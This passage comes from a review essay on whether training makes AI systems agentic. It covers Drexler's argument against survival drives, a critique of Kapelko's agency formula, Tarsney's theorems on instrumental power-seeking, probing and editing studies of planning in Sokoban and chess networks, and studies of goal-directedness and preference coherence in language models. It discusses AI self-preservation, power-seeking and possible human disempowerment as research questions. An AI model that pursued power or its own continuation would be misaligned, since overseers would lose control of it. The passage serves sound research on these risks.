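In *The Resource Frame*, Drexler accepts that selection shapes AI systems but argues that it favors performance rather than survival, and so doesn't produce animal-like drives. An animal that dies can leave no more descendants, so evolution built self-preservation into every lineage that survived. In AI development, training keeps the weights that perform well on tasks, and researchers keep the architectures, training methods and data that give good results. None of this requires any particular system to continue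 existing. Copies of a model can share what they learn and then shut down without that knowledge being lost.

Drexler expects AI systems to have "responsive agency" by default, meaning that they apply their intelligence when someone gives them a task. Like Boudry and Friederich, he compares this to domestication, which often left animals less able to survive in the wild. He adds that training a system to win a game does not train it to want to play often, or at all.

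Drexler allows for several exceptions, which he calls "contingent agency." Reinforcement learning in an environment can produce goal-directed behavior, and so can a design that maintains goals over time. Language models can also learn from their training text how people seek power or try to stay alive, and may imitate this when the context prompts it. If so, a base model may already be somewhat above the lower bound on agency, and later training could bring out behavior the model had already learned. Drexler thinks developers can change learned patterns like these more easily than they could change a basic drive.

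His case is strongest against the idea that AI systems must want to survive because animals do, and less conclusive about agency in general. Training doesn't reward a system for continuing to exist, but it can reward planning, and staying in operation helps a system finish many plans. The behavioral selection model also suggests that a pattern in the weights, rather than a running system, survives training. A pattern can persist because it earns reward, even if every copy of the system that contains it shuts down within an hour.

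Drexler says he only needs to show that some highly capable systems can remain bounded and steerable, while his opponents have to show that all such systems become dangerous. That standard is reasonable for deciding whether safe designs exist, but it is too low for deciding whether training generally pushes AI systems toward agency, because most lineages could gain agency even if careful developers prevented it in a few. Drexler shows that capable systems with little independent agency are possible, and that training need not push toward survival for its own sake.

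### A formula that predicts agency

In *Active Inference Agency Formalization, Metrics, and Convergence Assessments*, Kapelko (2026) tries to show mathematically that agency is likely to emerge in large models. Kapelko defines an agent as a system that balances curiosity and empowerment. Curiosity means looking for situations the system predicts badly, and empowerment means having many actions available, each with a different and predictable result. For example, a switch with four settings that produce four different lights gives 2 bits of empowerment, while one whose settings all produce the same light gives none.

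The proposed agency function is

$$A = \alpha L_{\text{curiosity}} + \beta L_{\text{empowerment}} + \gamma L_{\text{mesa}}$$

where α, β and γ set the weight of each part, and the last term covers any other goals inside the system. Kapelko argues that this function is smooth and convex, that networks can represent smooth functions efficiently, and that training solves convex problems quickly when their solutions are sparse. The paper concludes that agency has a high probability of emerging spontaneously.

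Several steps in this argument don't hold. Kapelko describes an agent as a system that minimizes *A*, but minimizing empowerment would mean giving up control, so that term would need a negative weight. The empowerment term also takes a maximum over possible actions, and the maximum of smooth functions need not be smooth. For example, the larger of *x* and −*x* is |*x*|, which has a sharp corner at 0.

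The paper states without proof that the function is convex, but neural networks generally make even simple problems non-convex. For example, suppose a network multiplies its input by two weights in turn and should return the input unchanged. Its error is zero when both weights are 1 and when both are −1. Halfway between, both weights are 0, so the network always outputs 0 and the error is higher. A convex function can't rise between two of its minimum points, so this error isn't convex.

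Kapelko also treats the size of network needed to represent a function as evidence of how easily training will find that function. For a network with 20 layers and 10 billion parameters, the paper assumes that the network's actual accuracy equals a theoretical limit and obtains an error of 10<sup>−360</sup>. The smallest positive number that standard 64-bit computer arithmetic can represent is about 5 × 10<sup>−324</sup>, so an ordinary training run could neither reach nor record such an error.

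The result about sparse problems has a similar weakness. It holds when only a few of the solution's many components are nonzero. Kapelko applies it to reinforcement learning, arguing that functions there are typically sparse. But a reward that rarely arrives is sparse in a different sense, and usually makes learning slower.

The paper also calculates what fraction of all possible functions are close to the ideal agentic one. If a function has *n* inputs and values between 0 and *M*, and every value must be within ε of the ideal, the fraction is about

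$$\left(\frac{2\varepsilon}{M}\right)^n$$

With 10 inputs, an upper limit of 1 and a tolerance of 0.1, the fraction is about one in ten million. But the same formula applies to nearly any other target, including a function that always returns 0.5. As Kapelko acknowledges, the fraction is tiny because there are so many possible functions, so its size is not evidence about agency in particular.

The most serious problem is that developers don't train models to minimize *A*. Showing that a system could learn curiosity and empowerment quickly doesn't show that it would learn them while training on something else. The paper's formula for curiosity is the same as the standard measure of error in text prediction. If an easily minimized formula were enough to produce agency, ordinary text predictors would already have made substantial progress toward it. At most, the paper describes a kind of agent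 that developers could try to build.

### Power as a means to most ends

A system that pursues goals may seek power because power is useful for many goals. Tarsney examines this claim without relying on the details of any particular environment. He assumes an agent that maximizes expected utility but whose goals are unknown, and he treats every way of assigning a given set of values to the possible outcomes as equally likely. In his sense, an agent has more power when it can bring about a wider range of probability distributions over outcomes.

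Suppose one path lets an agent choose among outcomes A, B and C, while another leads only to D. If every ranking of the four is equally likely, there is a 75% chance that the agent's favorite is A, B or C and that it therefore takes the first path.

Tarsney proves more general versions of this result. If one path offers everything that another does and more, an agent with random goals is more likely to take the path that offers more. If that path expands the agent's options in every direction, the agent is practically certain to take it, even at a small enough risk. Survival fits this pattern because an agent that survives can usually still do nothing. Free information can fit it too, because the agent can always ignore the information.

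Real choices usually open some options and close others, in which case it may be impossible to rank them by how much power they give an agent. For example, an agent might face four possible outcomes. One path lets it rule out any one of them, leaving the other three equally likely. Another lets it raise the chance of any one outcome to 1/2, leaving the others at 1/6 each.

| Agent's goals | Expected utility of ruling one out | Expected utility of boosting one |
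|---|---|---|
| Three outcomes are worth 1 and one is worth 0 | 1 | 5/6 |
| One outcome is worth 1 and three are worth 0 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of situations by power can predict what agents with unknown goals will choose. The proof uses cases like one in which an easily pleased agent wants to prevent the worst outcome, while an agent that is hard to please wants a better chance at the best.

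An agent's behavior is easier to predict when it has a good chance at absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty, because no agent that maximizes expected utility would prefer any other position. If future systems have many rivals, as powerful people do now, seeking power will often be risky, and the theorems will be much less useful for predicting what those systems do. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) goes further, arguing that neither the informal arguments nor the existing theorems establish a version of the instrumental convergence claim strong enough to support fears of human disempowerment.

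Tarsney's results apply to ideal agents. He doesn't argue that training produces agents that maximize expected utility, or that their goals will be anything like random. A trained system might even be averse to seeking power. He considers it far from obvious that a sufficiently capable system must be an agent, but he thinks people will probably choose to build increasingly agentic systems anyway, because a system that can carry out complex plans on its own can replace human labor.

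## Planning learned by small networks trained with reinforcement learning

Experiments can partly answer whether reward can turn a system that doesn't plan into one that does. Small networks that play games suit these experiments because researchers can read and edit the numbers inside them during play.

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) count a system as planning if it forms sequences of possible future actions, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts on the result. A habit links a situation directly to an action, such as pushing a box onto a target whenever the two are side by side. A large enough collection of habits can look like planning from the outside, so they examined the network's internal workings.

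The researchers chose a model-free learner, which has no built-in model of its world and no built-in search procedure. Programs such as MuZero plan because their designers gave them a search algorithm to run before each move. Model-free training only makes rewarded actions more likely, so if the learner ends up planning, it must have learned to do so during training.

### Reading a plan from the network's memory

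In the puzzle game Sokoban, the player walks around a small grid and pushes four boxes onto four targets. The player can't pull, so a box in a corner stays there, and a single push can make a level impossible. In the version Bush and colleagues used, pushing a box onto a target earned 1 point, pushing one off lost 1, finishing the level earned 10, and each step lost 0.01.

The network used a design that Guez and colleagues introduced in 2019. It has three layers of memory shaped like the board, with 32 numbers for every square in each layer. It updates this memory three times before each move and carries it over to the next move. After 250 million training steps, it solved 97.3% of new levels.

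To look for plans, Bush and colleagues trained probes, simple classifiers that predict a particular fact from a network's internal numbers. One probe took the 32 numbers for a single square and predicted which way the network would next push a box off it: up, down, left, right or never. They scored it by F1, which combines the share of its predictions that were right with the share of real pushes it found, and has a maximum of 1. In the second layer, the probe scored between 0.91 and 0.93 for the four directions. A similar probe given the board itself, including the eight neighboring squares, scored only about 0.4.

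The predictions, drawn as arrows on the board, usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The routes grew forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, often several at once. In one level, the first route sent a box down a corridor where it would have blocked the player from reaching another box. Within a few updates, a longer route that left the corridor open replaced it. When the researchers added a wall across a route mid-game, a new route formed around it. When they removed a wall to open a shortcut, the network sometimes kept the longer route. These are selected examples, so they show that the network can revise a plan but not how often it does.

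The plan is organized more by location on the board than by time step. Bush and colleagues also trained probes to predict what the network would do in exactly one step, two steps and so on up to ten, but those did only slightly better than probes that took the board as input.

### Editing the plan

A probe can find information that a network never uses, so Bush and colleagues tested whether the plans affected the network's behavior. They built levels with a short route and a long one, then edited the network's memory to favor the long one. The edits marked the squares on the short route as ones the player or box would never use, and added an arrow at the start of the long route. They counted an edit as successful only if the network then solved the level by the long route.

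| Layer edited | Player took the long route | Same, with random edits | Box took the long route | Same, with random edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 34% | 56% | 32% |
| 2 | 90% | 30% | 73% | 31% |
| 3 | 99% | 28% | 81% | 4% |

The 200 levels of each type were 25 designs in eight orientations, which limits their variety. But Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, found similar effects on difficult standard levels. Their probe predicted over 90% of box moves 50 steps ahead. Editing a box's planned direction changed the network's action accordingly 49.3% of the time. This rose to 82.5% when they tried all three alternative directions and counted a success if any of them worked without obviously ruining the level.

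When the researchers stopped editing, the network usually formed a better plan and followed it. This is the persistence that McShea looks for in goal-directed things, although here it lasts only until the end of a level.

### Time to think

If the network plans, more time before its first move should help it. Researchers can test this by making the player stand still while the network's memory keeps updating. In the 2024 study, six of these "thinking steps" raised the success rate by 4.7%.

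Bush and colleagues built levels in which a box sits next to a target at the entrance to a corridor. Pushing the box onto the target earns a point immediately but seals off another box at the far end. The network needed more thinking steps when its plan had to cover a longer distance. To solve at least half of the levels, it needed no thinking steps when the corridor was 2 squares long, two when it was 10 and three when it was 14.

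In a related set of 200 levels, the fully trained network solved none without extra time and the vast majority with it. So a network that can plan can still act greedily when the consequences are too far away for its plan to reach them in time. Editing the plan directly also let the network solve some of these levels, which is good evidence that extra time helps by improving the plan.

Bush and colleagues then tested checkpoints taken every million steps over the first 50 million steps of training. Checkpoints with more readable plans also gained more from five thinking steps. This correlation alone is weak evidence that the benefit came from planning, because many abilities improve early in training, but the editing experiments also support that conclusion.

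According to Taufeeque and colleagues, most of the benefit of thinking time had appeared by 70 million training steps. The benefit rose a little more until about 200 million steps, then held steady on hard levels and slowly declined on medium ones. This looks like agency rising until it is sufficient, but the benefit of thinking time measures agency only indirectly. A network that had learned to plan faster, or to pause when it needed to, would also gain less from forced pauses. Taufeeque and colleagues suspect that better pausing explains the decline on medium levels.

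The network learned to use extra moves to gain time for planning. Early in a level, the player sometimes walked in a circle without touching a box, even though each step lowered the score. The network's plans were worse than usual at the start of these circles and improved faster during them. Forcing the network to take six thinking steps at the start of a level eliminated about 75% of the early circles. When the researchers trained versions that could stand still for a smaller penalty, standing still replaced much of the circling.

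The network paused because pausing led to better plans, which later earned more reward than the pause lost, even though training did not reward pausing itself. *When Can Model-Free Reinforcement Learning be Enough for Thinking?* (2025) gives a formal model of this in which thinking emerges because it changes an agent's internal state in ways that improve its eventual action.

### How the network builds a route

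In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) worked out much of the mechanism. Their network's memory has 96 channels, each a grid of numbers covering the board. They found that 59 of these store routes. For example, a high number at a square in one channel means that a box there will go right.

Small blocks of weights extend each route from both ends, about one square at a time. Obstacles produce negative numbers, which the same weights spread back along the route, erasing it so that another can form. If there are two routes for the same box, the one with the higher numbers suppresses the other.

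Erasing what the 59 route channels had stored from earlier steps cut the success rate by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37 channels. Erasing a random 37 of the route channels still cut the success rate by 41.3%, so the gap wasn't only due to their larger number. Taufeeque and colleagues found the same kinds of mechanism in four other networks they had trained separately.

Researchers have disagreed about whether this process is a search. Bush and colleagues think it resembles a search that works from both ends. The 2024 study concluded, with low confidence, that the network doesn't generate several plans, score them and choose the best. The mechanism may partly reconcile these views, because routes compete, but that competition decides between them without an explicit score. The network usually takes the shorter of two routes because that route connects first, and nothing in the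 route channels measures length. Taufeeque and colleagues used this to make the network take the longer route.

### Changing the network, the game and the horizon

The network's design suits Sokoban unusually well, since its memory is a copy of the board and it updates several times per move. Bush and colleagues therefore tested other designs. A network with nine layers and one update per move solved 94.2% of new levels, and five thinking steps let it solve 5.3% more of the medium-difficulty levels. Another with one layer and nine updates per move solved 84.9% of new levels, and the same thinking time added only 0.8% on the medium-difficulty ones. Both trained for 100 million steps, compared with 250 million for the main network, so differences from the main network's results can't be attributed to design alone.

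Researchers used probes to find plans in both networks, and editing those plans changed the networks' behavior. The same was true of a 24-block network with no memory between moves, which refined its plan from one block to the next. It had a workable plan by the tenth block in two of the four levels the researchers illustrated. So planning in Sokoban doesn't depend on one special design, though all of these networks process the board as a grid.

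Changing the game made more difference. In Mini PacMan, the player collects food in a maze while ghosts chase it, and can briefly eat the ghosts after swallowing a pill. Bush and colleagues trained the main design on this game for 250 million steps but found little sign of a plan for the whole episode. After trying other possibilities, they could read from the network which squares the player would visit in the next 16 steps. These shorter plans often led to a pill or an edible ghost, and large parts of them changed as the game went on.

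One explanation is that long plans are less useful when moving ghosts keep disrupting them, so training produced only as much planning as the game rewarded. Another is that the original probe was unsuitable for Mini PacMan, where a player may cross the same squares many times. Bush and colleagues call these results preliminary and didn't report editing the plans, so the evidence for planning is weaker here than in Sokoban.

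The discount rate should matter too. Bush and colleagues used a rate of 0.97 per step throughout, so for a player 30 steps from finishing, the 10-point bonus was worth

$$10 \times 0.97^{30} \approx 4.0$$

That is four times the value of placing one box immediately. At a discount rate of 0.9, the bonus would be worth only about 0.4, and a greedy push that ruined the level could often earn more reward than protecting it. The same network might then learn greedy habits. Wu and colleagues found this kind of switch when they varied the discount rate in their evidence-gathering task, but the Sokoban results come from a single rate, so they can't confirm that it would happen there.

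### Look-ahead in chess, and habits that override it

A similar test has been run on a much larger network that plays chess. Leela Chess Zero, the strongest neural chess engine, normally combines this network with an explicit search. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studied the network alone, which chooses a move in one pass through 15 layers. The test used about 22,500 puzzles that the network could solve but a weaker version could not.

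In these puzzles, a probe could identify the move the player would make after the opponent's reply with 92% accuracy. The researchers then replaced the network's information about one square at a time with information from a slightly altered board. Replacing the information about the square where that later move would land had an unusually large effect on the network's immediate choice. In the tenth layer, this would lower the probability of the right move from 50% to 13%, for example. Excluding the altered square and the square of the immediate move, the most influential of the other squares would lower it only to about 37% on average.

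Leela is weaker evidence than Sokoban that reward alone can produce planning. Its network is trained to imitate the results of the engine's explicit search, so the designers supplied the planning it learned from. This training is closer to SWE-Master's imitation stage than to learning from reward with no planner to copy.

The look-ahead is also uneven. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) found traces of moves up to the seventh in a sequence, counting both players' moves, but the probe was much less accurate for the seventh than for nearer ones. The network could consider more than one line of play. However, the parts of the network that mattered most in puzzles where the opponent captured the piece that had just moved mattered much less in other kinds of puzzle.

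Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) found in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* that habit can override the right move even when look-ahead has found it. They worked out which move each layer of the network would have chosen, and collected 8,648 puzzles in which a middle layer had the right move but the final output did not. The look-ahead signals were still present in these puzzles. In 87.3% of them the solution involved a sacrifice, and in 68.3% the network replaced the right move with a quiet one. The network's estimate of who was winning favored the position after the right move in 97% of cases.

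Sandmann and colleagues suspected that the network had learned to prefer safe play, which works well in most games but fails in these positions. When they edited the second-to-last layer to put less weight on the opponent's threats, the network solved 71.7% of the puzzles. On a separate set of 10,000 puzzles, the edited network solved 519 that it had previously missed but failed 129 that it had previously solved, so playing safe had sometimes been correct.

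The training objective didn't reward these mistakes. When Sandmann and colleagues ran the search that produces Leela's training targets, it gave the right move an average of 93.1% of the weight in these positions. Such positions probably never came up in training, so the mistakes were never corrected. A researcher who measured a network's agency by the look-ahead inside it would therefore overestimate how far the network acts on that look-ahead.

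### From planning to goals

Taufeeque and colleagues call their Sokoban network a mesa-optimizer, which is a stronger claim than calling it a planner. A mesa-optimizer is a system that has learned to pursue a goal of its own through internal reasoning. They argue that the network's route channels act as a learned measure of value, and that this measure differs from the training reward because it ignores the penalty for each step.

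That is a reasonable use of the term, but the goal is only to connect boxes to targets on the current board. When Bush and colleagues gave their network boards with boxes and targets but no player, it still formed routes, even though no action could have any effect. In some of these levels, the routes later faded. This looks more like a route-finding process triggered by boxes and targets than a lasting aim to solve puzzles. Nothing in Sokoban rewards a network for taking the next level into account, gaining resources or staying switched on.

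The Sokoban networks also started with random weights, at the lower bound on agency, and the game, like the eight-part machine, requires planning. We would therefore expect some planning under any of the three readings. The comparisons with random probes and untrained networks check that the measurements work, but they don't replace a neutral control.

These experiments are much better evidence about what reward can do. Random rewards seem very unlikely to have produced routes that grow from both ends, retreat from obstacles and guide the player's moves. To test for a broader drive, researchers could take a network that already plans in Sokoban, keep training it on levels that greedy pushing can solve, and check whether its planning still grows.

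## How coherence and goal-directedness change with model size

The Sokoban networks learned to plan because a game rewarded them for it. Language models range from under a billion weights to hundreds of billions, so researchers can also ask whether larger models steer toward outcomes more than smaller ones. Larger models make more consistent choices between outcomes, but their mistakes don't reliably become more consistent. Researchers using a measure that allows for differences in skill have found no clear link between skill and goal-directedness.

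### Predicting behavior from a goal

The mouse looking for cheese is the running example in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, where MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) turned it into a formula. They compare two predictions of what a system will do. One assumes that it acts at random, and the other that it pursues a particular goal with some degree of reliability β:

$$\pi_\beta(a \mid s) = \frac{e^{\beta\,\mathbb{E}[U \mid a,s]}}{\sum_{a'} e^{\beta\,\mathbb{E}[U \mid a',s]}}$$

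Here *s* is the situation, *a* is an action, and *U* is how good the outcome is for the goal. When β is 0, every action is equally likely, and a higher β makes the best action more likely. For a single decision with *n* possible actions, the score is the largest improvement over random guessing that any β can give:

$$\text{MEG} = \max_\beta \, \mathbb{E}\left[\log \pi_\beta(a \mid s) - \log \tfrac{1}{n}\right]$$

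Suppose the cheese is equally likely to be on the left or the right, and the mouse moves toward it 80% of the time. Random guessing gives each move a log probability of −0.69. The best goal-based prediction averages −0.50, so the mouse scores the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always moves toward the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two moves. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because the cheese's location predicts the mouse's moves just as well.

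Success at an easy task is weaker evidence of a goal than success at a hard one. MacDermott and colleagues tested this in a small simulated world by widening the target from one square to as many as four. The best possible players then scored lower on goal-directedness, because more ways of moving would reach the target by accident.

The measure is hard to apply to language models. If the researcher may choose any goal, every system without randomness is perfectly goal-directed toward producing its own output, which is the problem Shah raised about coherence arguments. MacDermott and colleagues therefore warn that scoring a language model on the text it writes would reveal little.

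The measure also doesn't separate skill from goal-directedness. If two mice always head for where they think the cheese is, but one has a poor sense of smell and is right only 80% of the time, that mouse scores 0.19 and the other scores 0.69, although they pursue the cheese equally. A larger language model could outscore a smaller one for the same reason.

### Allowing for skill

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, dealt with this by asking how fully a model uses the skills it has:

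$$\text{GD} = \frac{R_{\text{actual}} - R_{\text{random}}}{R_{\text{capable}} - R_{\text{random}}}$$

*R*<sub>actual</sub> is the model's average result, *R*<sub>random</sub> is the result of acting at random, and *R*<sub>capable</sub> is the result the model would get if it fully used its skills. The researchers estimated *R*<sub>capable</sub> by testing each skill separately.

In one task, a model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. The blocks were 5 to 10 centimeters high, and the model could measure them as often as it liked, but each reading was off by about 10%. Two blocks picked at random make a tower of 15 centimeters on average. If a model measures well enough to reach 17 centimeters but builds only 16, it scores (16 − 15)/(17 − 15) = 0.5. A model that measures less well and could reach only 16 scores 1 if it builds a 16-centimeter tower.

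Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. All of them took fewer measurements per block when measuring was a step in a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro, for example, measured each of five blocks once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and started building anyway. The researchers found that longer conversations did not explain the drop in performance.

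More capable models were not clearly more goal-directed. Two GPT-4 models were nearly perfect at building a specified tower, but did no better than the others when they also had to work out which tower to build. Models ranked similarly across four tasks, which suggests that the goal-directedness score reflects something stable. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash, the two newest models, came closest to full goal-directedness. Goal-directedness may therefore have risen over time, but eight models are too few to establish this.

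These scores rest on the assumption that models try harder on short tasks than on long ones. If a model is careless on the short ones too, the estimate of its skill will be too low and the estimate of its goal-directedness too high. Everitt and colleagues also point out that developers may have trained models to be brief, which would discourage repeated measuring. If so, training would have pushed against persistence in this case.

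### A poor map or a weak goal

A system may also fail because it has misread its surroundings. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, researchers tried to distinguish this from a lack of goal-directedness by looking inside GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI. The model saw a text map of a grid with walls and moved one square at a time toward a goal. It did equally well when the researchers rotated or mirrored the grid, but made more mistakes on larger and more crowded grids.

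Probes trained to reconstruct the map from the model's internal activity identified about 70% to 75% of the squares correctly. They were poor at finding walls, but usually placed the model and its goal within two squares of their true positions. Of the moves that were mistakes on the real grid, 57.9% on average were good moves on the reconstructed map. Many apparent mistakes may therefore have been sensible moves based on an inaccurate map. Some of these moves would match the reconstructed map by chance, since two of the four possible moves are often equally good in an open grid. In mazes with no circular paths, only 37.4% of the mistakes were good moves on the reconstructed map.

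Other probes found traces of plans. They predicted the model's next move correctly 66.5% of the time from its activity after it had written out its reasoning, up from 41.5% before. But they predicted longer sequences better from the earlier activity, getting the first five moves right 7.3% of the time, compared with 0.1% for guessing. This evidence is weaker than the evidence from Sokoban because editing a single layer of the network didn't change the model's moves.

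The researchers then added keys to the grids. When a locked door blocked the way, the model collected the key and reached the goal in all 100 attempts. When they removed the door, the model still picked up the useless key 17% of the time, and 75% of its wasted moves were toward the key. Given two equally short routes, it took the one with a useless key 67.3% of the time. The researchers suspect that the model associates keys with progress because keys often help players advance in games.

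So a model can reliably take a necessary intermediate step and still tend to pursue something that only looks like one. The study tested only one model, so it can't show how size affects either tendency. But a larger model with a more accurate internal map would make fewer mistakes even if it steered no more strongly toward its goal.

### Choices that fit a ranking

Researchers have studied the effect of size more directly by testing whether models make consistent choices. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked 23 chat models to choose between two outcomes at a time from a set of 500, such as receiving a kayak or global poverty falling by 10%. The open models had between 0.5 billion and 405 billion weights. The researchers presented each pair in both orders and usually repeated each question ten times.

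They then looked for utilities that would explain the answers. Each outcome *x* has an average utility μ<sub>x</sub> and a variance σ<sub>x</sub>², and the chance that a model chooses *x* over *y* is

$$P(x \succ y) = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu_x-\mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2}}\right)$$

where Φ converts its input to a probability using the bell curve. If the averages are 1 and 0 and both variances are 0.5, the model should choose *x* 84% of the time.

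Utilities predicted larger models' choices better than smaller models' choices. Preference cycles, like the one that cost the fruit trader money, were also rarer in larger models. In the largest, less than 1% of sampled triples were cycles, compared with the 25% expected from choosing by coin toss.

Fewer cycles don't necessarily mean that a model has acquired a ranking it lacked before. Suppose a model has a fixed ranking and follows it with probability *q* in each choice. The chance that three choices form a cycle is

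$$q^2(1-q) + q(1-q)^2 = q(1-q)$$

Even a model with a consistent ranking of three options will sometimes choose in a cycle (A over B, B over C, and C over A) if it doesn't always follow that ranking. The chance of a cycle is 9% if each choice follows the ranking 90% of the time, and about 1% if each does so 99% of the time. A larger model might have fewer cycles only because it understands the descriptions better and answers more reliably. Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models were more decisive.

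Some of their other results are more relevant to goal-directedness. Larger models gave gambles values closer to the average utility of the possible outcomes. They also tended to value a situation according to where it was likely to lead, and this pattern weakened when the researchers replaced the realistic probabilities with unrealistic ones. When asked open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time.

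Larger models also had more similar preferences, which Mazeika and colleagues attribute to overlapping pre-training data. If they are right, 23 models provide much less than 23 independent pieces of evidence. Some of the consistency may also come from learning to predict similar text rather than from any reward for pursuing goals.

### How much the wording matters

A language model's answer can depend on how a question is asked. On close calls, GPT-4o tended to answer "A" and Claude 3.5 Sonnet "B," regardless of which outcome had that label. Mazeika and colleagues interpret this as a way to express indifference when the question forces a choice. They average the answers over both orders, which makes the utilities fit much better. This is reasonable, but the resulting ranking describes an average over prompts and may not predict the answer to a particular one.

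The researchers also changed the language, wording, punctuation and labels, and placed questions after long software logs. The utilities stayed very similar in GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, so the particular phrasing of the questions is unlikely to explain the results for those two models.

More recent work questions whether one ranking is enough to describe a model's preferences. In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) tested seven open models on jokes, moral dilemmas, city populations and the half-lives of atoms. They checked a stricter condition than the absence of cycles. If a model usually chooses A over B and B over C, it should choose A over C at least as often as it makes either of the other choices. All seven models violated this condition significantly, even when the researchers kept the prompt and order fixed.

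This doesn't contradict the low rate of cycles. Suppose a model chooses A over B 52% of the time, B over C 99% of the time, and A over C 71% of the time. There is no cycle, but 71% is lower than the condition allows. A single ranking could still produce these numbers if the utility of A varied much more than the utilities of B and C, which the formula used by Mazeika and colleagues permits.

Some violations are harder to explain as noise. When asked whom a runaway car should sacrifice, GPT-OSS-20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete over a male executive and the executive over an old woman, but strongly favored sacrificing the old woman over the athlete. Independent noise around a single ranking can't produce this cycle as a stable tendency.

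Chawla and colleagues propose that a model draws on several internally consistent rankings, one of which determines any given answer. This often predicted new choices better. Gemma 4 31B needed only one ranking for three of the subjects but about three for jokes, while DeepSeek-R1 14B needed nearly five for the moral dilemmas. The estimate for DeepSeek is uncertain because their method was less reliable at recovering five rankings in artificial data. The seven models differ in too many ways to show an effect of size.

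Consistency may also depend on the type of question. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, asked models to estimate what a person would pay for various items. If someone would pay $30 for one item and $20 for another, they should pay $10 to exchange the second for the first. The models' estimates were not consistent in this way, and the researchers concluded that no single utility function could summarize them faithfully. The models were judging someone else's preferences, so the results are weak evidence about the models' own preferences.

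### Choosing an outcome and working for it

A model can state a preference without acting on it. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) therefore made 20 models, ranging from Llama 3.1 8B to GPT-5.4, carry out the tasks they chose. More capable models again had stronger preferences and fewer cycles, so the trend isn't limited to hypothetical outcomes.

The models chose the shorter version of a tedious job, such as alphabetizing a list, more often than they chose the shorter version of a creative one, and the difference was larger in more capable models. Wang and colleagues argue that training objectives don't easily explain such preferences, since developers often reward models for doing tedious work. If so, some consistent preferences may be by-products of training that selects for something else useful.

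In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tested whether models work harder for outcomes they prefer. They first fitted utilities for seven models, and these utilities predicted 94.4% of held-out choices. They then asked the models for essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical failures and translations. Each prompt described a competition and promised that, if the entry won, a sponsor would fund an outcome from either the top or the bottom third of the model's own ranking.

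| What changed in the prompt | How often blind judges preferred the first version |
|---|---|
| A highly ranked outcome instead of a low-ranked one | 51.2% |
| An appeal to try hard instead of no appeal | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer instead of "skilled" writer | 61.2% |
| A harmful outcome instead of no outcome | 40.5% |

The first result is indistinguishable from chance. The models could have done better, because a direct appeal improved their work enough for the judges, which were also language models, to notice. The harmful outcomes came with the same kind of promise from the sponsor and did affect quality, so disbelief in the promise does not easily explain the first result. Zhou and Ackerman chose those outcomes because developers had probably trained models to avoid them. This suggests that consequences affect a model's work when training has taught it to respond to them, and that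 ranking outcomes consistently is not enough to produce this effect.

The study doesn't compare model sizes, but it limits what we can infer from studies that do. As models get larger, their stated preferences could become steadily more consistent without the models working any harder for what they prefer.

### Errors that differ from one attempt to the next

*The Hot Mess of AI* approaches coherence through failure. A model that pursues the wrong goal should fail in the same way each time, while one that loses its way should fail differently. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) therefore split a model's error into two parts:

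$$\text{Error} = \text{Bias}^2 + \text{Variance}, \qquad \text{Error-incoherence} = \frac{\text{Variance}}{\text{Error}}$$

Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the correct one, and variance is how much its answers differ between attempts. Error-incoherence is 0 if the model always makes the same mistake and 1 if its errors are entirely inconsistent. The researchers usually collected at least 30 answers to each question. They tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science and general knowledge questions, SWE-bench, and questions about AI risk.

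Error-incoherence rose with the length of the reasoning or the number of actions in all of these settings. Long reasoning usually means a hard question, so Hägele and colleagues also compared attempts at the same question. Attempts with more reasoning than the median were about as accurate as those with less, but their errors were less consistent. However, giving models a larger reasoning budget slightly reduced error-incoherence in most cases.

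In Qwen3 models of up to 32 billion parameters, error-incoherence fell with size on easy general knowledge questions. On the hardest ones it stayed flat or rose, though the rise was noisy.

Hägele and colleagues also trained networks of different sizes to imitate a procedure that moves step by step toward the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As the networks got larger, their bias fell faster than their variance, so they improved more at aiming for the right point than at reaching it consistently. The networks had learned to predict each step from a correct position, but then had to continue from the positions they had predicted themselves, so small errors could build up.

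A model can become more reliable while its error-incoherence rises. Suppose a software agent passes a test on a fraction *p* of its attempts. Its error is 1 − *p*, its squared bias is (1 − *p*)² and its variance is *p*(1 − *p*), so its error-incoherence is *p*. Error-incoherence is therefore 0 for an agent that always fails and 0.9 for one that passes nine times out of ten.

With two tests, improvement can move the measure in either direction:

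| Agent | Passes test 1 | Passes test 2 | Total error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 50% | 0% | 1.5 | 0.17 |
| Medium | 100% | 0% | 1.0 | 0 |
| Large | 100% | 50% | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The medium agent always passes the easier test and always fails the harder one. The large agent has begun to pass the harder test, so it now fails it only occasionally. A similar pattern could explain why error-incoherence fell on easy questions but not on hard ones, without any change in how strongly the models pursued goals.

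### The dispute over the measure

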